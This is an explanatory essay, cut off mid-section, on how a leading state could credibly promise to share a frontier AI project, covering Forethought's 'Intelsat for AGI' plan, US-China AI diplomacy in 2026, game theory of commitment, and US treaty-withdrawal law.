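# Commitment devices and phased transfer schedules for sharing a frontier AI project

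## What a leading country would be offering to share

A frontier AI project is the organisation, staff, computers and models that a country or company uses to build the most capable AI systems. Researchers have proposed that the country hosting the most advanced project (the leading state) should share it with other countries (the partner states), which may be allies or rivals. The leading state would make this offer while the project was still largely on its own soil and under its own laws, so it could break its promise after partner states had relied on it. Two kinds of remedy recur in the proposals. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a state lose something by breaking a promise, or makes breaking it impossible. A phased transfer hands over access, control or ownership in steps, either on set dates or when stated conditions are met.

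The most detailed version of an offer is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts can. The note treats the United States as the leading state and gives practical reasons for it to share. Partners would help pay for training runs, the largest of which will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends hold. Foreign engineers might hesitate to work on a project that left one country wholly dominant. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips and could threaten to withhold what they make. Partners would want to join because a country with no part in the first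 AGI project risks losing any say over what comes after it. Forethought also favours sharing as a way to keep any single country, and any would-be dictator inside it, from controlling AI far beyond human ability.

### The parts of a frontier project

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the largest models have a trillion or more. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, so the product of a very expensive training run fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further.

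The code includes the software that trains the model and the software that runs it for users. Much of its value lies in methods that get more capability from the same amount of computing. The data are the text, images and recordings the model learns from, and large collections of practice tasks that a program can grade automatically.

Compute means the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. A good AI chip of the early 2020s does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in practice, so a run of that size would take one chip about 80,000 years, or a hundred thousand chips between nine and ten months. Installations that large need their own power supply and are hard to hide or move quickly.

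Staff know-how is the hardest part to describe and probably the hardest to hand over. It includes knowing which experiments have already failed, how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong, and which odd results are worth a week's investigation. Little of this is written down, and people learn it by working with others who have it.

A dispute between governments would affect these parts differently. Weights, code and data are files, and a country that has given away a copy cannot get it back. A data centre stays where it is, and whoever controls the building can use it. Staff take their know-how home with them, if their government lets them leave.

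### Five things an offer might transfer

A leading country could offer partners income, access to its models, a vote on decisions, the model weights, or the ability to build the next model. One way to compare these offers is by what a partner would still have if the leading country changed its mind.

Income is the easiest thing to give. Under Forethought's terms, companies and private individuals may buy equity in the project and receive profit in proportion to their investment, but they get no voting rights, so they have no say over which models the project trains or whom they serve. Countries outside the project that keep its rules divide 10% of the equity among themselves, half in equal portions and half by population, but only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board of governors. A country that has invested nothing therefore receives income without a seat.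 If the project stopped paying, that country could complain and keep what it had already received, but it could not vote to restore the payments.

Access to models usually means access through an API, which lets a customer send requests to a model on the owner's computers and receive the answers without ever holding the model. The owner sets the price and the limits, and can close the account. Governments can also cut off remote access quickly, as recent American policy on rented chips shows. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week that remote access "has been curtailed".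 The rule concerns rented computing rather than finished models, but access to a model through an API is at least as easy to cut off.

Sharing income and access is benefit-sharing. It can be worth a great deal to the countries that receive it, and Forethought also wants outsiders to gain from the project so that they have less reason to steal its weights or race against it. But the leading state still decides what the project builds and for what purpose. Power-sharing begins when a partner can stop some of the project's work or continue it without the leading state.

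A vote is the mildest form of power-sharing, and its value depends on which decisions it covers. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes a project that Washington would run from day to day, with other countries getting real influence over a fairly small number of large decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to set on the principles the AI is trained to follow. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide everything else alone. This deliberately makes the offer more palatable in Washington, but it also means that partners could not control routine choices about staff, spending and research, which can settle a good deal before anything reaches a vote. A vote also has no effect unless the people who run the data centres act on the result.

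If the leading state shares the model's weights, no later government can reverse the transfer. A partner with a complete, working copy and enough chips keeps a capable model whatever the leading state does next. For the same reason, a leading state will hesitate to share them. Every extra copy is another target for thieves, and a partner could strip out the model's safeguards or use it for purposes that the others had ruled out. AI also advances so quickly that a partner holding only last year's weights would soon have an obsolete model. Under Forethought's plan, each founding country would hold only an encrypted part of the weights that is useless alone. This would give the founders a way to block the model's use without giving any of them a working copy.

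A partner could keep up without the leading state only if it could build the next model itself. That requires most of the parts described above at once: chips and power on the partner's own territory, the code and the data, and staff who have done the work before. The leading state has most reason to withhold this ability, because a partner that can build alone can also race alone, with whatever safety standards it likes. Forethought's plan would put some of the data centres in partner countries, but a partner would also give up some of its independence by joining. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and an outside country that exceeded the computing limit without permission would lose its benefits.

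### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. China could join later as an ordinary member. Votes would follow equity, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight founders together. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.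 Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, all with kill switches that the leadership of every founder could use. The founders would hold the model weights in encrypted parts, if this proves feasible, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts. The arrangement would be interim, and the members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

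The stated purpose of the kill switches and split weights is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. But the proposal is unfinished on this point. The plain-English draft treaty in its appendix includes the division of data centres between countries and the two-thirds vote, but leaves out the kill switches, the split weights and the separate consent of the founders. A government that signed this draft would get the votes without the safeguards meant to protect them. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications and does not currently plan to take it further. The note includes specifics to give others something definite to criticise, with the expectation that many are wrong.

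### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the United States and China, whose rivalry most of these proposals address, are at a much earlier stage. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington. The governments agreed to establish a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the official Chinese list of results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

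A White House fact sheet listed the same two results but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also restated the September agreement on incident alerts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers these remarks, also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

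The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump called for more cooperation in areas including farm products, energy and super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

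IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump had also told the APEC leaders his government would oppose any attempt to "control and stifle SI". It describes the regulation he rejected as "robust", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish word for "globalist". If the Turkish report is right, the remark bears directly on international control. In either case, it is hard to imagine him proposing to put American AI under a foreign veto.

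Neither the eight September points nor the published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain an offer to share a frontier project. Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange only information, including views on risk, perhaps testing methods, and warnings when something goes wrong. That could prevent an accident or a misreading, but it transfers no income, models, votes, weights or capacity to build. The two governments' public diplomacy has not addressed sharing a project, but these documents cover only what they chose to publish. A third country could have made an offer, or either government could have made one in private.

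Suppose Washington made the offer on Forethought's terms. The partners would put money into the joint project and give up training their own frontier models, in return for votes, parts of the weights and shared control of the kill switches. The United States would give up little of immediate value at signing, since AGI would not yet exist. Once it did, these concessions might be the only thing preventing one government from having sole control of it. The partners would have reason to doubt the offer, because by then the president who signed might have left office, or might still be there with a far larger lead.

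## When a promise to share power is credible

A government can sincerely promise to share power and later have stronger reasons to break that promise than to keep it, so its partners could doubt the promise without suspecting bad faith. If they foresee this, they will refuse, and both sides lose a deal they wanted. Economists and political scientists call this the commitment problem, and worked out most of its logic before anyone applied it to AI.

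Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that this right is the power to make a promise, because few people would lend to a company beyond the reach of the courts. The essay, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would promise not to inform on him. Both would gain from a binding promise, but they may find no way to make one. Governments often have the same problem as the prisoner, because no court can force a powerful state to keep its word.

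Wise and well-meaning leaders have the problem too. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build levees there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it.

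In both examples, the government's aims stay the same, but its original plan stops being its best choice once other people have acted on their expectations. Kydland and Prescott found that this happens even when policymakers are not short-sighted, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations about their choices shaped what people did earlier. An offer to share AI resembles a patent in this respect, because once the partners have paid and stopped training their own models, the leading state already has much of what it wanted from the promise.

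### The keep-or-renege condition

A leader will keep the promise only if:

value of sole control − value of shared control ≤ cost of reneging

Whether a promise to share power is credible depends on what the person deciding whether to keep it values at the time, including security, profit, prestige and re-election. It also depends on what that person would lose by breaking it, such as foreign supplies or support at home. A penalty that falls on the country ten years later may matter little to a president with two years left in office.

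The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| | Sole control | Shared control | Gain from reneging | Cost of reneging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 | The leader keeps the promise |
| After the lead grows | 300 | 150 | 150 | 20 | The leader reneges |

The value of sharing to the leader has also risen, from 90 to 150, but the value of sole control has risen far more. Partners who expect the conditions in the second row will not be much reassured by those in the first. For the promise to be credible at signing, what the leader would lose by reneging must at least equal the largest gap between the two values that partners expect while they depend on the promise.

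Nobody can measure these quantities, so partners would have to guess how a particular leader, or an unknown successor, would weigh them. The condition also treats the promise as a single choice. When the parties trade many small concessions, each must consider the later exchanges it would lose by breaking its promise.

A leader who values shared control more than sole control needs no commitment device. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If a race could end in war, or in AI systems that nobody controls, winning it might be worth less than a share in a safer project. But the partners would be relying on the leader to keep this preference, and the risks of racing may look smaller to a leader who is already far ahead.

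### Why a fast-growing lead defeats bargains

Political scientists have studied a growing lead as a cause of war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be a peaceful division that leaves both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that states can still fail to agree on one, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour in the future the terms it accepts now.

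In one version of the argument, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every round. State 1 would win a war with probability p, and after the first round this rises by an amount Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the benefit. Once state 1 is stronger, it will accept no less than it could expect from fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d) a round, whatever it promised before. If state 2 cares enough about the long run, it will do better to fight at once whenever:

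Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the two states are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the benefit. State 2 can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, a round from fighting now. If state 1's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7, waiting leaves state 2 with 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44, so it does not attack. If the chance is about to rise to 0.8, waiting leaves state 2 with only 0.36, so it attacks. The threshold for attacking is a rise of 25 percentage points.

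Powell shows that the same mechanism can account for coups and civil wars. His general condition for a bargain to fail is:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in the future. M₁ and M₂ are what each could secure by using its power, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right-hand side is what the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift matters because the rising side can credibly offer concessions only while it is still weak. If its power jumps within one period, it can hand over only that period's benefits before its promises stop being credible.

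Both sides in this model already know everything about each other, so greater openness would not save the bargain. Partners in an AI project might use their leverage while they still had it, for instance by withholding chip-making equipment or training their own models. A rival might even attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI against them. According to the paper, credible reassurance would be difficult, though perhaps possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs, if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them. Reassurance is more promising if adversaries are unsure, which the paper regards as the realistic case, and might then be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

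Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The theory may therefore be better at predicting when a promise will fail than how the disappointed side will respond.

### Four ways to repair the promise

One remedy is to raise the penalty for reneging, from 20 to at least 150 in the example. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet gives him a reason to refuse a higher price. But the seller could pay the outsider to release the buyer, so the bet binds him only if the outsider is unwilling or hard to reach. Bets with many outsiders would be harder to undo.

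For a promise about AI to stay credible, the penalty for breaking it would also have to grow with the leader's advantage. A fine fixed at signing would not grow, and losing the partners' engineers or chips might even matter less over time if better AI let the leader do without them. The partners can also release the leader from its promise. A leader far ahead could pressure a dependent partner to do this, and so escape the promise without breaking it.

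The leader could instead give up the ability to renege. Schelling observed that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. If the leader cannot run the project without something that only its partners have, the size of the temptation no longer matters. This protection lasts only until the leader finds a replacement, and a gain of 150 is a strong reason to look for one.

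Handing over before the gap opens instead lowers what sole control will later be worth. Suppose the partners already have a capable model, along with the computers and staff to improve it. A leader who broke away would then have competitors, and going alone might be worth 165 instead of 300. If sharing is still worth 150, the gain from reneging is only 15, and the original cost of 20 is enough to deter it. The houses on the flood plain have a similar effect, because once they are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. The leader has to make this transfer before knowing how large the lead would have become, and may be unable to reverse it.

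Finally, the leader could give the decision to someone else. Schelling's example is a car insurer, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A court or an international board might gain nothing from the leading state having sole control, and so not be tempted to release it from the promise. This works only if the leader cannot dismiss, bribe or coerce the people who decide.

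### Threats, signals and verification

A commitment device changes what a leader will later want to do, or be able to do. A threat of mutual harm may need such a device too, but a threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas a promise to share power is worth something only if the leader keeps it. Partners could threaten to cut off chip-making equipment if the leader reneged, but this would give the leader more reason to keep the promise only if the leader believed the threat. The leader might doubt it, because the partners' own companies would lose sales. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä adds that credible commitments can make threats more effective as well as agreements more stable. That paper is about bargains between AI systems. If such systems help to carry out a promise to share power, they may themselves give partners reason to doubt it.

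Signals of good intent are easy to confuse with commitment devices. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, for instance because voters would punish them. They sink costs when they spend resources at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Lisa Martin's *International Institutions* (2010) credits Fearon with clarifying a distinction that earlier writers on international relations had often muddled.

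Suppose the leading state spends 30 on a joint research campus in its own capital. This may show that the present leader is serious, but the money is spent whether or not the leader later reneges, so the leader still chooses between 300 from reneging and 150 from sharing. A data centre on a partner's territory also costs money, but the leader cannot easily take the data centre back, so it can be both a signal and a commitment.

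Leaders seem to prefer commitments that leave them a way out, at least where war is concerned. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) examines commitments to go to war since 1945 and finds that states usually avoid binding themselves. Every alliance treaty of the period contains language flexible enough for a member to stay out of an ally's war without violating it, and Reiter found no clear violations. He attributes this reluctance to the fear of being dragged into the wrong war, and does not extend the claim to other kinds of commitment. But if leaders come to see the loss of control over AI as a comparable danger, partners should expect similar escape clauses, and they could learn little from a perfect record of compliance with a treaty that contains them.

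Verification lets partners check whether the leader is keeping the promise, but it does not by itself give the leader a reason to keep it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building safeguards into AI chips, warns that agreements based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if key states thought a state could plausibly join and then defect to get ahead.

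Many penalties, however, depend on verification. If the partners have only an even chance of noticing a breach, a penalty of 20 amounts to 10 on average, which barely covers the gap at signing. Schelling noted that parties may have to base their agreement on something they can observe, even if they care about something else, as when a company pays a salesman for sales because it cannot measure effort. Partners in an AI project might likewise have to base theirs on chip counts, since they cannot inspect each other's intentions.

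### Four changes of heart

A leading state could go back on its promise in several ways, and a device that prevents one may do nothing about another.

The mildest case is a new policy, in which a successor wants to leave the agreement but obeys the law. For example, a candidate might win an election after campaigning against foreign vetoes over American AI. The new president would give notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause, meet every obligation during the notice period, and leave on the day it ends. This could happen even if the lead had not grown. If the new president values sharing at 60 and the predecessor valued it at 90, the new president gains 40 by leaving and loses 20.

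Evasion means that the leading state formally complies with the agreement while stalling or working around it. For example, it might still attend joint board meetings but keep foreign engineers waiting eighteen months for security clearance and class its strongest new model as an internal research tool, outside the agreement. Each decision has an innocent explanation, so the partners cannot agree on whether there has been a breach, and nobody imposes the penalty.

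In a seizure, the leader uses state power to override the safeguards. For example, a president might declare an emergency and send soldiers into the data centres, where officials order the engineers to disable the foreign kill switches. If a court rules against the president, the president might ignore it. Penalties that work through courts, elections or a free press have little force against a leader who can overrule or silence them, so partners would need safeguards that the soldiers could not reach.

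Even the leader who made the promise may have reason to abandon it if a larger lead makes sole control worth more. For example, three years after signing, the project's newest system might be able to do a decade of weapons research in a month. The president who negotiated the treaty has the same values but now faces the situation in the second row of the table, and might withdraw lawfully, evade the agreement or seize the project.

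### Binding a successor

Writers on commitment often compare it to Ulysses ordering his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster, who explored the comparison in a 1979 book, had suggested that some democratic institutions work in the same way. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) took back much of this claim as it applies to constitutions. He had come to mostly agree with his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that political actors try to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster finds the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

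Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives examples of constitution-makers binding other people. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The assembly that wrote it remembered the soldiers whom Louis XVI had gathered around Versailles in 1789, and the king had no veto over the text. Elster also imagines a constitutional assembly in which 51% of the members want to protect property but expect to lose their majority. While they still have it, they can bind their opponents and successors by passing a rule that only a 67% vote can repeal. He also finds some real self-binding, as in Hungary, where the assembly of 1989–90 created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

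A president who offers to share an AI project may be more like that 51% majority than like Ulysses. Because the president's term is fixed, the agreement would bind the president for only a few years and successors after that. Some presidents might want the agreement mainly because it would constrain a rival at home. The president's sincerity would then be poor evidence that the promise will last. A successor never agreed to it, may have won office by opposing it, and can reasonably ask what right a predecessor had to settle the matter.

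Elster also points out that only international institutions with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund, can hold a society to its commitments from outside. Even an unamendable constitutional clause cannot prevent people from acting outside the constitution. He cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought that making orderly change easy was less dangerous than trying to make a form of government permanent.

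Partner states are outside the leading state's society, so they could hold it to the promise if they kept something that a successor needed and could not seize. They should also allow a lawful way to revise the terms, because a successor with no legal way out may resort to force.

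## Treaties, domestic law and the right to leave

The obvious way for a leading state's government to bind its successors is to sign a treaty, because it obliges the state and not just the current government. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* is the main statement of the rules. Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars a state from using its own laws to excuse a breach. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

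A treaty makes reneging somewhat less attractive. A state that breaks one gives the other parties grounds to suspend their own obligations and claim compensation, and other governments may trust it less. But most treaties also allow lawful withdrawal, and a state that withdraws this way faces milder consequences than one that simply stops complying.

### How a state lawfully leaves

Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits a state to leave a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's. Article 54 allows a state to leave by following the treaty's withdrawal clause or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no such clause, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

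Arms control treaties often let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal from If Anyone Builds It for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, uses the same formula and requires twelve months' notice. Under this formula, the state that wants to leave judges its own interests, so it must give a reason but doesn't have to show that the reason is sound.

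A leading state might also appeal to Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, and argue that its lead had grown beyond anything the parties imagined. This would probably fail. Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the state's remaining obligations. A treaty to share AI exists because the parties expect one of them to pull ahead, and the drafters could say so in the preamble. Under Article 45, a state also loses this argument if it learns of the change and carries on as though the treaty were in force.

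### What kind of promise a president can make

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. That usually takes votes from both parties, which may help the promise last, as it did with the Panama Canal treaties. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), needs only an ordinary act of Congress but binds the country just as firmly under international law. A political commitment, such as the Iran nuclear deal, needs no vote and creates no legal obligation, so a later president can drop it immediately. A secret promise is weaker still. In 1946 Congress, largely unaware of Roosevelt's wartime atomic agreements with Churchill, outlawed the sharing Roosevelt had promised Britain.

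Congressional approval has not made agreements much harder to leave, although it makes them harder to enter. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the president could withdraw the United States from NAFTA without further legislation. Congress had set no limits on withdrawal when it approved the agreement, according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*.

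### Who decides that the United States is leaving

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the nineteenth century, presidents generally shared the decision to end a treaty with Congress or the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority in 1899, and over the next century it became normal for presidents to act alone.

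The Supreme Court has only once taken up whether a president can leave a treaty without Congress's approval, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing diplomatic relations with Beijing, and members of Congress sued. The trial court ruled for them and the appeals court for Carter. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question, meaning one that the elected branches must settle between themselves. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress had taken no formal action against the president, but added that the Court would have a duty to decide if Congress ever did. The dismissal left presidents free in practice to withdraw from treaties, without establishing that they have a legal right to do so.

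George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal court dismissed the case. Donald Trump gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in February 2019, citing Russian violations. Congress had not passed a law against either withdrawal.

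The Open Skies Treaty allows its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory and requires six months' notice of withdrawal. Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to warn it 120 days before giving that notice. Trump gave notice on 22 May 2020 without waiting. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defends this by arguing that only the president has the power to execute and end treaties, so Congress cannot impose a delay. The executive branch had apparently never made so broad a claim in public before. Some members of Congress protested, but it took no formal action.

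If Trump had waited the 120 days, he could have given notice on 19 September 2020 at the earliest, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. Joe Biden, by then president, could have revoked the notice. Instead, the United States left on 22 November 2020, between the election and the inauguration. Biden's government later decided not to rejoin, so the delay might have changed nothing. But the episode is discouraging because so little was at stake. The Senate committee that considered the treaty in 1993 expected it to bring the United States only marginal direct benefit. A president who would not wait four months to leave a treaty on surveillance flights might not wait to leave one on AGI either, although Congress might also resist more.

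### The NATO statute

In 2023 Congress passed what appears to be the first American statute forbidding a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. Section 1250A of the annual defence law requires either the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress before the United States can suspend or leave the North Atlantic Treaty. It also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before any suspension or withdrawal.

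Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of its two lead sponsors. In 2026, as Secretary of State, he said that Washington would have to re-examine its relations with NATO after the Iran war (Al-Monitor, 2026). That April, Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

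The legal argument against a president who defied the statute would be fairly strong. Congress has now taken the formal action that Powell found missing in 1979. In a 2012 passport case, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a statute is constitutional when the executive refuses to follow it, even in foreign policy. Under the usual test for disputes between the branches, a president who acts against a statute can win only if the power is exclusively his.

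Finding someone who can sue is harder. American courts hear only plaintiffs who have personally suffered a concrete injury, and individual members of Congress usually do not qualify. An early Senate version of the statute provided for suits on behalf of either chamber, but negotiators dropped this from the final text. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a day on which scholars, litigators and congressional staff tried to identify possible plaintiffs. Their candidates included Americans who work directly for NATO, perhaps fewer than a hundred people, and defence contractors, who could lose a lot of business but are reluctant to sue the administration that buys from them.

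An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems. When Congress approved the treaty, it could authorise each chamber to sue. It could also write the partners' rights into ordinary statutes, for example by giving partner companies an enforceable claim to a share of computing time. A president cannot repeal a statute by leaving a treaty, and a company that lost its computing time would have an injury that a court could recognise.

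Even a victory in court might achieve little. Participants in the Brookings session pointed out that the North Atlantic Treaty requires the United States to take so few actions that a hostile administration could obey an injunction and still severely weaken the alliance. One reported that European governments worry less about a formal exit than about Washington leaving key posts empty and blocking exercises and decisions. A rule about withdrawal does not prevent this kind of evasion. An AI treaty would do better to specify duties that a judge could order an official to perform by a certain date, such as delivering a stated amount of computing each month, than to promise consultation.

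Some members of Congress want a further law, the NATO Shield Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*). The act would still face the objection that the Office of Legal Counsel raised in 2020.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

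Recent American exits show that a notice period sets the date on which a new president can leave a treaty but does not prevent the exit. Trump gave notice under the Paris climate agreement on 27 January 2025, a week after taking office, and the exit took effect exactly one year later, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records. He had already taken the country out once, and Biden had rejoined in February 2021, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Both the 2025 notice and the 2026 exit followed the law as written.

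In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies and agreements, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They include the 1992 UN climate convention, a treaty that the Senate had approved. The order told officials to act immediately, and for UN bodies it defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part or pay, as far as the law permits. But the United States remains a party to the convention until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so a country can stop taking part in a treaty more than a year before it legally leaves.

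The World Health Organization (WHO) is a test case for a treaty without an exit clause. Its founders deliberately left one out, its principal legal officer says in an account from Michigan Public (2026). Only the United States reserved a right to leave, on one year's notice and with its dues paid. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the withdrawal was complete on 22 January 2026, but the United States had not paid its dues, and the WHO does not accept that it has left. According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, the other members agreed to suspend its vote from May 2027 if it still owes some $280 million. The suspension is a weak penalty because the US government no longer wants to vote.

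Argentina had reserved no right to leave the WHO but left anyway, citing Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention (Think Global Health, *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*, 2026). In May 2026 the WHO's assembly took note of the departure but declined to recognise it (Sassmannshausen, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, 2026). The WHO had treated seven Soviet-bloc countries the same way after they walked out in 1949 and 1950. It called them inactive, and they later returned without reapplying.

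The missing clause did not stop any of these countries from leaving, but it made it easier for a later government to return. Easier return would be less useful in an AI project. A country can resume reporting diseases after several years away, but if partners were shut out of a frontier project for that long, the leader might no longer need them.

### How far law binds China's leaders

If China were the leading state, partners could expect even less protection from domestic law. China's constitution is stricter on paper than the American rule, because it gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and abrogate important treaties. But the Communist Party controls that body. In 2018 the full Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. Chinese courts also cannot strike down a decision of the leadership as unconstitutional.

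International rulings have not constrained Beijing on matters it considers vital. It rejected the 2016 award against its claims in the South China Sea as null and void, although it had joined the convention under which the tribunal sat. The United States similarly refused to accept a judgment of the International Court of Justice over Nicaragua in 1986. Compared with the United States, China has the advantage that its leaders seldom change and do not come to office by campaigning against their predecessors, so partners would have less to fear from a new policy. The greater risk would be that a leader stays in power long enough for the stakes to change.

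### The case for leaving an exit

Since exits are so easy to use, partners might want a treaty without one. Political scientists have given two reasons why this could backfire.

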